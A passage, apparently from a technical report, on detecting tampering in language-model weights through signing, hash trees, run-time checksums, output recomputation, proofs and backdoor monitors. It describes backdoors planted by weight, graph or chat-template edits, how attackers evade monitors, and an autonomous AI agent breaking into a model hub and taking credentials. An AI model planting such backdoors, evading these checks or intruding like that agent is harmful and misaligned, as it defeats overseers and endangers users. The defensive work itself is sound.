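Comparison is also much less informative when someone has fine-tuned or quantized the model since its release. Nearly every weight then differs from the developer's version for legitimate reasons, and a planted edit is a small part of the total difference. Unless whoever made the changes kept a trusted copy of the result, a defender has to look for traces of tampering in the altered weights themselves.

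## Hashes and signatures before a model is loaded

A cryptographic hash lets users check a downloaded model against the original without a second, trusted copy, which few of them have. The developer computes a short value from the original file, and the user computes it again from the download. If the two values match, so do the files. The user still needs to know that the first value came from the developer, which a digital signature can confirm.

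### What a hash can show

SHA-256, the usual hash function for signing models, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. It reads the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running value through 64 rounds of additions, bit shifts and logical operations. If one bit of a block flips, a few bits of the running value change at first, more change in the next round, and by the last round about half of the 256 bits are different. The function mixes every later block into this altered value, so the difference carries through to the final hash.

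Three well-placed bit flips can get past the error-correcting code on a graphics card, but there is no publicly known practical way to edit a model and keep its SHA-256 hash. An attacker would have to try about 2^256 variations of the edited model to find one that matches.

Websites often print a file's hash beside the file. That catches a damaged download, but an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the hub's production infrastructure and took several credentials that its services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users of unsigned models had to rely on that assurance, because the hub stored both the files and their hashes. If a developer had signed a model with a key kept elsewhere, users could have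 checked the model themselves.

### Signing the whole folder

A released model is a folder of files that includes the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer's vocabulary. The publisher hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The publisher then signs the manifest with its private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files.

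The user first verifies the signature with the publisher's public key, because an attacker could have replaced the manifest. The user then recomputes every hash and rejects the folder if a file is missing, has changed or isn't in the manifest. Extra files matter because a program may automatically load a script or additional weights that it finds in the folder. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, which explains how to verify the company's Granite models, tells users of older versions to exclude some of the version-control system's own files from the check. A verifier should keep such exceptions few, since the signature doesn't protect files that the check skips.

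A valid signature identifies a key, and the user has to know whose key to expect. The people behind the fake EleuterAI page could have signed their edited model with their own key. Users therefore need to get the public key from somewhere an attacker on the hub can't reach. IBM publishes many of its models on Hugging Face but lists the expected certificate fingerprints on its own website, and users get the root certificate from DigiCert, an outside company. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instead has users download the certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the model. Someone who took over that service could replace both, unless the user had already saved the certificate.

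Most signed models now use OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets in a single signed unit. The format works with company certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

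A signing key that a company uses for years is worth stealing, so Sigstore uses short-lived certificates. The person or program signing a model logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign that model. Sigstore also records the signature in a log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. The log doesn't prevent the insider from signing, so it helps only if someone monitors it.

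### Finding which part changed

An ordinary hash shows that a file has changed but not where. A hash tree can show both. The publisher cuts the file into pieces, hashes each one, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. For four pieces with hashes h₁ to h₄, the tree is

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

where H is the hash function. If someone alters the third piece, then h₃, h₃₄ and the root change, while h₁₂ stays the same. A user who has the publisher's tree starts at the root and follows the mismatches down to the third piece.

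A model with eight billion bfloat16 weights takes up 16 gigabytes, or about 15,300 one-megabyte pieces of about 524,000 weights each. The user can find an altered piece in at most 14 steps down the hash tree, which takes up about a megabyte. To find the exact weights that changed, the user needs only the original of that piece.

Trees also speed up hashing, because a computer can hash many pieces at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025; unrelated to the Nvidia product of that name) focuses on hash computation because models and datasets have become so large.

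Hashing only a random sample of the pieces would be faster still, but it is a poor defence against small edits. If m of N pieces contain changes, checking k pieces at random finds at least one of them with a probability of roughly

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the number of checks needed grows in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of pieces in the file and m is the number that have been changed. When all the changes are in one piece, a verifier has to check 95% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding them.

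Fogel and colleagues ran a full check on the 176-billion-weight model before and after planting a backdoor in it. Their verifier accepted the clean, signed model. After the edit, it rejected the model and flagged exactly the six tensors (named arrays of weights) they had altered. Any correct hash check should pass this test, so the result mainly confirms that the manifest covered the right files.

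Covering every part of a model is harder when it has a separate memory. Fogel and colleagues note that operators may keep this memory in ordinary cloud storage, with looser access controls than the main weights, because they expect to update it often. Their manifest therefore ties the memory file to a particular version of the model. If each part had only its own signature, an attacker could combine a genuine but outdated memory with a newer model, and both signatures would be valid.

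### Who signs, and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April, and the specification followed in June. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and calls itself the first major hub to offer signatures. It now uses the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting the format.

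IBM has signed all its models on Hugging Face since Granite 4.0, though it still describes model signing as experimental and warns that updates may break existing checks. Granite 4.2 and earlier versions use Sigstore, but version 5.0 and later use certificates, so a company that automated the old check has to rewrite it.

These are individual publishers, and nobody seems to have counted signed models across a whole hub since the specification came out. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) included Hugging Face, but its measurements predate the current tools.

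Even when a publisher signs a model, the user's software may not check the signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with internal checksums, but users have to run the signature check themselves. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports more generally that publishers have started signing models, but that signatures still have to be checked manually when a server downloads a model.

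Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used open-source system for serving models. The server would refuse to start if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the verifier crashed. If a missing signature were allowed, an attacker who controlled the storage could get past the check by deleting it. The strict rule does, however, let the same attacker keep the service from starting. The proposal also includes a mode that only issues warnings, meant for a limited period while operators adapt. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design when the paper came out in July 2026.

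Hashing a model as it downloads can take almost no extra time, so speed is not a good reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes, the size of a 70-billion-weight model, in 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived changed that by less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards took the total to 57 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. The disk in this test was fairly slow, so the processor could easily keep up. With much faster storage, hashing on a single processor core could become the bottleneck, and an operator would want to hash pieces in parallel.

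### What a valid signature leaves open

A developer can unknowingly sign a model that has been tampered with, and each step before signing adds an opportunity for tampering. NVIDIA signs models after training, optimization and packaging, just before publishing them. Sigstore recommends that the training system itself sign the model, which leaves less time for tampering. Neither practice protects against a backdoor that the developer trained into the model, knowingly or not, so detecting one requires other methods.

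An attacker who steals a signing key, or takes over the system that uses it, can sign an altered model. An attacker who controls only the storage can substitute an older model that the same publisher signed. The older model's signature is still valid, but it might have a known weakness. Kliukovkin's proposal deals with this by having the operator specify the expected model and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. An operator can also record the exact hash of an approved model, which rules out every other file but means updating the record with each new release.

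The check also cannot detect changes made to the files afterwards. In KServe, the verified files sit on a volume that other programs in the same unit may be able to change. If only the main serving program restarts, it loads those files again without a new check. Detecting changes made in memory, as in Eclypsium's attack, requires checks on the running system.

Some model formats, such as ONNX, store a computational graph, the list of operations that a program applies to the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) planted a backdoor by altering this graph without changing the trained weights. They conclude that traditional model checksums are ineffective against this attack, which is true of checksums that cover only the weights. A manifest that hashes every file in full would catch the change if it happened after signing, because the graph is part of the exported model.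 Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph and keeping a public registry of hashes for verified graphs.

Other formats store no graph, and the operations are in the serving software. The model's publisher doesn't control that software, so the operator has to verify it separately. The chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads, should be checked just as carefully. Fogel and colleagues showed in an earlier study that hidden instructions in a template can act as a backdoor.

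### When someone converts the model

A signature on the original weights doesn't cover a quantized version, because quantization produces a new file with a new hash. Many people who run models on their own computers download 4-bit versions in the GGUF format, prepared by volunteers or companies other than the developer. Whoever made the conversion could sign the new file, but that signature wouldn't rule out a backdoor added during the conversion.

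Liu and Tsai argue that whoever converts a model should sign a record of everything that went into the conversion, so that anyone could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. The record has to cover the original weights, the quantization settings, the software and how it was compiled, parts such as the tokenizer and chat template, and the calibration file, if there is one. The calibration file contains measurements from running the model on sample text, and the quantizer uses them to decide which weights need the most precision.

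A check of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 found usable files in 198. None of the 198 recorded how the quantization software had been compiled, partly because GGUF has no field for such details. Nineteen named the software's release. In up to 148 cases, the original weights and any calibration file were available, so someone willing to guess the remaining details may well be able to reproduce the files.

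Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from one publisher, on two kinds of processor. The table shows how many they reproduced bit for bit.

| Information used | x86 processor | Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and the files it links to | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the exact format of each tensor | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the right compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

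The formats matter because a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully determine them. The publisher had stored some tensors more precisely than the standard recipe does. The compiler setting controls how a processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits can get two answers for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. It gets 0 if it rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. Differences like this can make the quantizer choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored integers.

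In a separate test, turning off the combined operation made the results agree across both processors for every format. This had no measurable effect on quality in the one model tested, whose perplexity was 10.750 instead of 10.744. It looks like an easy fix, although it isn't the software's default. Two of the files that still failed on the Arm processor differed only in how they encoded blocks of zeros, which doesn't affect the model. The file that failed on both processors came from an older release that adapted itself to the publisher's processor.

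The calibration file was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself and include its hash in the signed record.

A verifier that accepts small differences between the rebuilt file and the published one can miss tampering. Legitimate rebuilds differed enough to hide small, randomly placed changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and the statistical test also missed a targeted edit. In a model with eight billion weights, 0.2% is 16 million, while the smallest language-model backdoor described above needed only 6,144. Edits that change each weight by a large amount would be easier to detect. An exact match is much stronger evidence than a close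 one, even if the verifier had to guess some of the settings. A mismatch proves tampering only if the record is complete and a legitimate conversion can produce just one result.

Repeating the conversion exposes a dishonest converter, but not a problem in the original weights. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare full-precision weights so that quantizing them produces harmful behaviour, even if the converter does not tamper with the weights. Repeating the conversion would reproduce that behaviour.

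Merging two models is usually simple arithmetic on their weights, so in principle a third party could repeat it from a good record. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, because it can take many hours on several GPUs and small rounding differences build up. A signed record can still list the model and data used, but users have to trust whoever did the training, or hardware that can attest to what it ran. Sharif has drafted a framework of signed records that runs from the training data through fine-tuning and quantization to the model's answers. It is an individual proposal with no official status, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards.

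Current practice is a long way from this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a tag naming the model they came from, and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the models without a source model tag were trained from scratch, so they had no source to name. Even when the tag is present, it doesn't identify the exact file used, so an investigator may still have no trusted copy for comparison.

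## Checks while the model is running

A signature on a model file can't reveal changes made to the weights after a server loads them. To detect these changes, an operator has to compare the running model with a record made when the model was intact. The record can describe the weights, the model's answers or the computation that produced those answers.

### Checksums over weights in memory

Researchers developed most of these checks for image classifiers with 8-bit weights. They mainly wanted to stop attacks like the one by Rakin, He and Fan, which ruins a classifier by flipping about ten carefully chosen bits.

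Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divide each layer's weights into groups, add up each group and keep two bits of the sum M:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. The operator stores these bits where the attacker can't change them, and the server recomputes them whenever it fetches the weights. Flipping the highest bit of one weight changes M by 128, so S_B always changes. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the check misses them.

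RADAR makes this harder to exploit by building each group from weights scattered across the layer and using a secret key to reverse the signs of some of them. An attacker without the key can't pick two flips that are certain to cancel. However, two flips that fall in the same group still cancel half the time, so most of the protection comes from the scattering.

On ResNet-18, ten bit flips cut accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%, and RADAR caught 9.6 of the ten on average. It added 1.8% to the running time in a simulation, compared with 9.7% for a standard checksum. The paper's summary gives an increase below 1%, but that figure is for RADAR without scattering the weights. Changes to lower bits are harder to catch. Flipping the lowest bit changes M by 1, which alters the two check bits only about once in 128 cases. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who avoided the highest bit needed about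 three times as many flips to do similar damage. Needing more flips would deter someone using Rowhammer more than someone who can write to memory directly.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, apply a stronger checksum to fewer weights. It processes a layer one byte at a time:

h_i = T(h_{i−1} ⊕ x_i)

Here x_i is the next byte, ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two numbers have different bits, and T is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255. In a two-bit example, suppose T turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and h starts at 0. The data 1, 2 then gives a checksum of 3. Changing the data to 3, 2 gives 1, which reveals the change, but changing it to 3, 3 gives 3 again. Since T never maps two inputs to the same output, altering one value always changes the checksum. If a second value is also altered, one of its four possible values restores the original checksum, or one of 256 in the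 full version. An attacker who knew T and the secret order of the bytes could choose that value.

To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers that seem most vulnerable. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that it caught every attack while checking as few as one layer, with no false alarms and less than 1% extra running time. But Liu, Yin and colleagues (*NeuroPots*, 2023) ran a similar attack on a small classifier three times with different data, and no layer had bits flipped in all three runs. A fixed choice of layers can therefore miss an attack, especially if the attacker knows which layers the defender checks.

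NeuroPots instead tries to draw the attacker to particular weights. A weight's gradient is the activation of the neuron it comes from, multiplied by an error signal from the neuron it feeds. Liu and colleagues raise the activations of a few decoy neurons, so that the weights leaving them have large gradients and look like good targets. The server then checks only those weights, which make up about 0.5% of ResNet-34. The check added 0.69 milliseconds to a run of 13.45 milliseconds.

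In one set of tests, about 70% of the flips hit decoys, and the defence detected every attack because one hit is enough. If each of ten flips has a 70% chance of hitting a decoy, all ten will miss about six times in a million. But a single flip would miss the decoys 30% of the time, and one flip can ruin a language model. The decoys also don't attract an attacker who chooses weights by some other method, such as knowledge editing. An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, although an extended version of the defence raised the number of flips this attacker needs from 14 to as many as 243.

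An attacker can also target the checking program. Developers sometimes compile a model into a standalone program, whose instructions sit in memory alongside the weights. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average across 13 compiled image classifiers, flipping any one of 2.9% of the instruction bits could reduce the model to guessing. A flip in the instructions could also disable a checksum test. BitShield therefore uses a checksum of the instructions as a key to decode numbers that the test needs. If someone alters the instructions, the numbers decode incorrectly and the test raises an alarm. BitShield stopped 97.5% of attempted attacks and added 2.5% to the running time.

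### What a full scan costs

Simple arithmetic suggests that a GPU can checksum every weight quickly enough for regular scans, although papers on language models often argue that checking every weight is impractical. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025), for example, calls exhaustive comparison infeasible for large models. Eight billion bfloat16 weights take up 16 gigabytes, which a GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second can read in 8 milliseconds. Generating one token for one user takes about as long, because the GPU has to read nearly all the weights for that too. A scan every minute would use 0.013% of the GPU's time, and a scan every second would use 0.8%. Two such GPUs can scan a 70-billion-weight model split between them in 35 milliseconds.

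These figures cover only the time needed to read the weights from memory. Computing a simple sum should add little to that, but a cryptographic hash needs much more arithmetic and could take several times as long. Even if a scan took 100 milliseconds, running one every minute would use less than 0.2% of the GPU's time.

The objection is stronger when the comparison needs a complete second copy of the model. Karamat and colleagues point out that the speed of the disk or network then limits how fast the check can run. At the download speed in Kliukovkin's test, fetching 16 gigabytes would take more than four minutes. A defender can avoid fetching the whole copy by storing a hash of each piece of the model, as with files, and fetching original weights only after a mismatch.

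As with files, checking random samples is a poor way to find a small edit, even over many passes. Suppose an attacker has altered one of the model's 1,000 blocks and the server checks ten random blocks per pass. Each pass has a 1% chance of finding the change, so the chance after 100 passes is only 63%, and reaching 95% takes 299 passes. If the server instead works through all the blocks in turn, still checking ten per pass, it is certain to find the change within 100 passes. Shuffling the order at the start of each round keeps an attacker from predicting which blocks come next.

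An operator has little reason to wait hours between scans, because a scan takes so little compute and an attack can do harm quickly. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that ruined an image classifier in 66 seconds, and Eclypsium says its own took under a minute. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) argue in *LM-Fix* that long intervals are safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing an experiment that took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. But most of that time goes into finding weak cells, which an attacker can do in advance.

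A full scan is probably the best of these checks for an operator who controls the servers, because it works regardless of what the edit does or whether anyone has used the trigger. But an attacker who controls the host could alter both the scanning program and the stored checksums, so the scan works best against someone who can disturb the GPU's memory but has no other access.

### A test input for language models

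LM-Fix is one of the few run-time checks tested on language models. The operator runs the intact model on a fixed text and saves the last layer's output. Later, the server runs the same text again and checks that the output matches exactly. By default, it does this after generating each reply and holds the reply back until the test passes.

Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. The table shows the share of flips they detected in six of those models using test texts of different lengths. It also shows how much the longer tests added to the time for a reply of up to 200 tokens.

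| Model and storage format | Detected, 10 tokens | Detected, 200 tokens | Added time | Detected, 1,000 tokens | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, 8-bit integer | 96.7% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit float | 68.4% | 97.1% | 2.2% | 99.2% | 8.9% |
| QwQ, 8-bit float | 72.3% | 95.7% | 2.8% | 97.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bfloat16 | 69.1% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
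| Qwen2-7B, bfloat16 | 65.8% | 91.4% | 3.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, float16 | 67.0% | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |

A longer text probably helps because it activates more neurons, so fewer flipped weights go unused. The paper's headline figure of more than 94% is an average for the 200-token test, and five of the ten models fell below it. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The check also caught every attempt by two published attacks that flip between 5 and 25 bits, though this result comes from only one model, which has three billion weights.

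This test runs the whole model, so it can reveal a faulty arithmetic unit, which a scan of memory can't. Comparing the model's output numbers is also much more sensitive than comparing its text. An edit that changes one fact usually shifts those numbers slightly on unrelated texts too, and an exact comparison could reveal the shift even though it is too small to change any words. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested only bit flips, so nobody has shown how well the method finds planted facts or backdoors.

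Karamat and colleagues object that one fixed text may leave some neurons inactive and that an attacker could exploit this. Using several texts and keeping them secret would help. The exact comparison also needs the same software, type of GPU and number of simultaneous requests each time, since changing any of these can change the rounding.

### Watching the answers

An operator can also monitor the model's answers, which doesn't require access to its internals. Many of the bit flips described earlier made a model return blank text, repeat itself or run to the length limit. A server can count such replies with almost no extra computation, and a sudden rise is a good reason to reload the model.

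Detecting fluent wrong answers requires a different test, such as a dozen school maths problems with known answers. An operator who flags any model that gets fewer than four right would catch Xu and colleagues' altered Llama model about 99% of the time and wrongly flag the intact one about 0.5% of the time. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest similar tests for future work, along with checking whether a model's answer stays the same when someone rewords the question.

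None of this helps much if the edit changes one fact or takes effect only when a trigger appears, because the test questions are unlikely to include either. Live traffic may contain the trigger, but a monitor has to recognise that the resulting answer is wrong. If the model has recommended one software package instead of another, the answer may look reasonable.

Tests also have to reach the altered copy of the model. In the earlier example, where one of fifty groups of GPUs is altered, a prompt sent to the public address has a 2% chance of reaching the altered group. A tester would need to send 149 prompts for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. An operator should therefore test each group separately, which an outside customer usually can't do.

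Customers can still compare a service with a reference copy if the model is open. They send the same prompts to both, collect many answers and test whether the two sets could have come from the same model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe one such test from earlier work, which uses a measure of similarity, k, between two texts. Its standard form is

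difference = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

where a and a′ are answers from the service, and b and b′ are answers from the reference copy. If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much between the sets as within them, and the difference is close to zero.

Comparing a sample of a service's answers with the original model's can reveal that the service is running a different model, but it can't be used to check a particular answer. An edit that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 95% chance of affecting at least one answer in a sample of 3,000, but it would usually affect only a few, which the test would probably miss. A difference doesn't prove tampering either, because providers of the same open model can get different results if they use different chat templates, quantization or serving software.

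### Recomputing a sample of real answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking real traffic instead of test prompts. A trusted server logs each prompt and reply, along with the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. A separate machine with a trusted copy of the model then recomputes a random sample of the replies.

Comparing runs is difficult because the same unedited model doesn't always give identical results on the same input. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.01. A GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling.

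Rounding errors rarely change the text. Suppose the model gives "and" a probability of 0.600 and "but" 0.400, and the seed produces a random number between 0 and 1. The model writes "and" if the number is below 0.600, and otherwise writes "but". If rounding moves the boundary to 0.601, the choice changes only when the random number falls between 0.600 and 0.601. In the experiments, rounding could have changed the choice for about 2% of tokens. The checker therefore estimates how likely each logged token is, allowing for small rounding errors, and flags tokens that those errors can't easily explain.

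Checking a reply takes less hardware time than writing it, because the checker already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once. By the paper's estimate, this uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. Rechecking 1% of replies would therefore add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the hardware time.

Rinberg and colleagues designed the system to stop thieves from hiding stolen weights in a model's replies. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, it cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the paper's summary gives it as below 1% and its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. The checker classifies each token separately. If the rate is also per token, a 500-token reply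 would contain up to five false alarms on average at a rate of 1%, and about one reply in twenty would contain any at 0.01%.

The experiments didn't test altered weights, but the same comparison should reveal an edit whenever it changes a reply that the system rechecks. Rinberg and colleagues cite related work that could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Converting a model to 4-bit changes nearly every weight, so this result is weak evidence about how well edits to a few neurons can be detected.

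Recomputation has an important advantage over test prompts for detecting backdoors. The operator doesn't need to guess the trigger, because the log includes the prompts that contained it. If the system rechecks 1% of replies and the trigger has been used 100 times, there is a 63% chance that it has rechecked at least one triggered reply. A reply that the backdoor rewrote would probably differ from the expected text in many places. The system would still have a 99% chance of missing a backdoor that was used only once.

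The method works only if the log and the checking machine are secure, the checker's copy of the weights is genuine, and the attacker cannot predict or influence which replies the checker selects. The operator also has to keep customers' prompts long enough to recheck them, which creates a privacy risk.

### Proofs that a customer can check

A customer who doesn't trust the service, and has no GPU to repeat the work, needs evidence that takes little computation to check. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the service sends a commitment with each answer. This is a short value computed from the model's activations, and the service can't later match it to different activations. The customer then picks some layers and positions, and the service reveals the activations there and proves they are the ones it committed to. The customer recomputes the chosen values from the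 genuine weights.

The service finds a polynomial f whose values at agreed points are the activations. The proof relies on the fact that if f(ω) = y, then f(X) − y is divisible by X − ω. For example, if f(X) = X² + 1, then f(2) = 5, and X² + 1 − 5 = (X + 2)(X − 2). If the service falsely claimed that f(2) was 6, it would have to divide X² − 5 by X − 2, which leaves a remainder. The customer tests this relation at a secret point hidden in the system's public settings, so the service can't construct a false answer that passes. The real scheme uses polynomials with several variables, which are faster to compute for large tables of activations.

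Baser and colleagues compared their method with four others on Llama-2-13B, which took about 10 seconds to produce an answer. Two of the four, TOPLOC and zkLLM, are in the table below. TOPLOC records the largest activations in the last layer, and the customer repeats the run to compare them. zkLLM uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the service carried out every step of a computation correctly.

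| Method | Extra time for the service | Time for the customer | Customer's GPU memory | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 0.14 s | 0.08 s | 71 GB | 83% |
| TensorCommitments | 0.10 s | 0.01 s | none | 96% |
| zkLLM | 803 s | 4 s | none | 100% |

For the service, TensorCommitments adds just under 1% to the time for an answer. On three newer models, it detected between 95% and 96% of attacks at similar or lower cost. But the attacks on weights in these tests added noise to whole matrices, and much smaller edits would be harder to find. If the check selects an altered layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's values is wrong and the customer checks k values at random, the chance of detection is at least

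p × [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

If p is one half, 1% of the values are wrong and the customer checks 100 of them, the chance of detecting the edit is 32% per answer. Changing one weight in W_down makes only one output value in 4,096 wrong for each token, so the chance falls to about 1.2%, assuming that the customer checks the block's outputs. Later layers don't raise it, because they process the wrong value correctly. Checking more answers does raise it, but the scheme ignores errors below a set tolerance, so it could miss some edits however many answers the customer checks.

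An attacker inside the service might know how customers choose which layers to check. In tests with such attackers, every attack escaped detection when customers always checked the layers that seemed most sensitive, though only 4% of the attacks changed the output. When customers chose layers at random, 20% of attacks escaped, and 11% of all attacks both escaped and changed the output. The scheme also depends on a one-time setup. Nobody may keep the secret point afterwards, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Several parties can run the setup together so that customers don't have to trust just one.

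A zero-knowledge proof covers every step, so it leaves no gaps for a small edit, but it is slow. Even if 803 seconds covers the whole answer, the proof takes about 80 times as long as the answer. Rinberg and colleagues put the time for models of this size at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, so a 200-token reply would take from half a day to several days. For now, such proofs are practical only for an occasional, very important answer. The customer also needs a commitment to the genuine weights, since a service could otherwise give a valid proof that it had run a tampered model.

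### Attestation

Attestation uses hardware to report what a server has loaded. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the processor and the GPU each return a signed report containing that number and hashes of the firmware and other software they measured at startup. Including the number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The customer checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with the expected values.

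A standard report covers the software but not necessarily the weights. To include the weights, the loading program has to hash the model and add the hash to the report. The customer has to trust that program, whose hash is also in the report. The customer needs only the model's expected hash, not a copy of the weights, so this can work for a closed model too.

Checking a report takes very little time, and a service can do it once per session instead of once per answer. Confidential computing adds overhead while the model runs, mainly from encrypting the data that passes between the processor and the GPU. The check has no statistical error rate, because a hash either matches or doesn't. False alarms can still occur, for example if the operator updates the firmware and the customer's list of expected values is out of date.

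The customer has to trust the chip makers, the secrecy of the signing keys inside the chips and the isolation of the protected machine. The report describes what the server loaded. After that, only the isolation protects the weights, and it doesn't stop a malicious package inside the serving program from rewriting them. The next report could still contain the same hashes. An operator can reduce this risk by regularly scanning memory from inside the protected machine and including the scanner's hash in the report. Customers could then confirm that the scanner had started, and the owner of the hardware could not alter it unnoticed. Malicious code with enough permissions inside the machine could still switch the scanner off.

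## Detecting tampering without a trusted copy

Every weight check described so far needs a record made when the model was intact. People who download a model that someone else has fine-tuned, merged or quantized often have no such record. Some can get the version the publisher started from, but must then judge whether the changes since then are benign. Others have only the suspect file and must look for signs of tampering in its weights.

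### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the earlier version can subtract the old weights from the new ones, one matrix at a time, and split the result into simple parts:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into parts. Each part is a rank-one change that responds to inputs along a direction v and pushes the matrix's output along a direction u. The singular value σ measures the part's strength, and the strongest part comes first.

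A ROME edit adds a single rank-one matrix to a weight matrix. Fine-tuning adds many, but the change that teaches a narrow behaviour tends to be concentrated in a few of them. Each training example adds a multiple of g hᵀ to a weight matrix, where h is the matrix's input and g is the error signal. If hundreds of examples contain the same trigger and the same target response, their contributions point in similar directions and add up, while contributions from unrelated examples partly cancel.

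Suppose quantization has changed every entry of a W_down matrix with 4,096 rows and 12,288 columns by a random amount of typical size s. The largest singular value of that noise is about s × (√4096 + √12288), or 175s. A rank-one change with the same total squared size has only one nonzero singular value, s × √(4096 × 12288), or about 7,100s. An edit could account for only a thousandth of the total squared change and still stand out from the noise. Real fine-tuning is less random than this noise and leaves strong directions of its own, so an auditor can use a strong direction to decide where to look, but not as proof of tampering.

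The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the earlier version.

### Monitoring the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor the model while it runs. They take the 20 strongest output directions from the change in each of two matrices per layer, then measure how closely the model's internal vector for each token lines up with each direction. They record the range of these measurements over ordinary conversations and flag any conversation with a measurement outside it.

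If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that the nth conversation causes a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged at least 99.8% of triggered conversations for seven of them, 93% for another and 67% for the last, with false alarms below 1% for all nine. The paper's text gives the range as 93% to 100%, omitting the 67% shown in its table. They attribute the 67% to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had probably widened the range that the monitor treated as normal.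 The monitor did much better in a rerun with other trigger words.

A monitor like this can stop a backdoor the first time someone uses it. It is less useful for deciding whether to adopt a model, because it can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the sample conversations. When Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, some of the strong directions corresponded to emoji, school-style mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. All of these look like traces of ordinary training.

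### Reading a summary of the change

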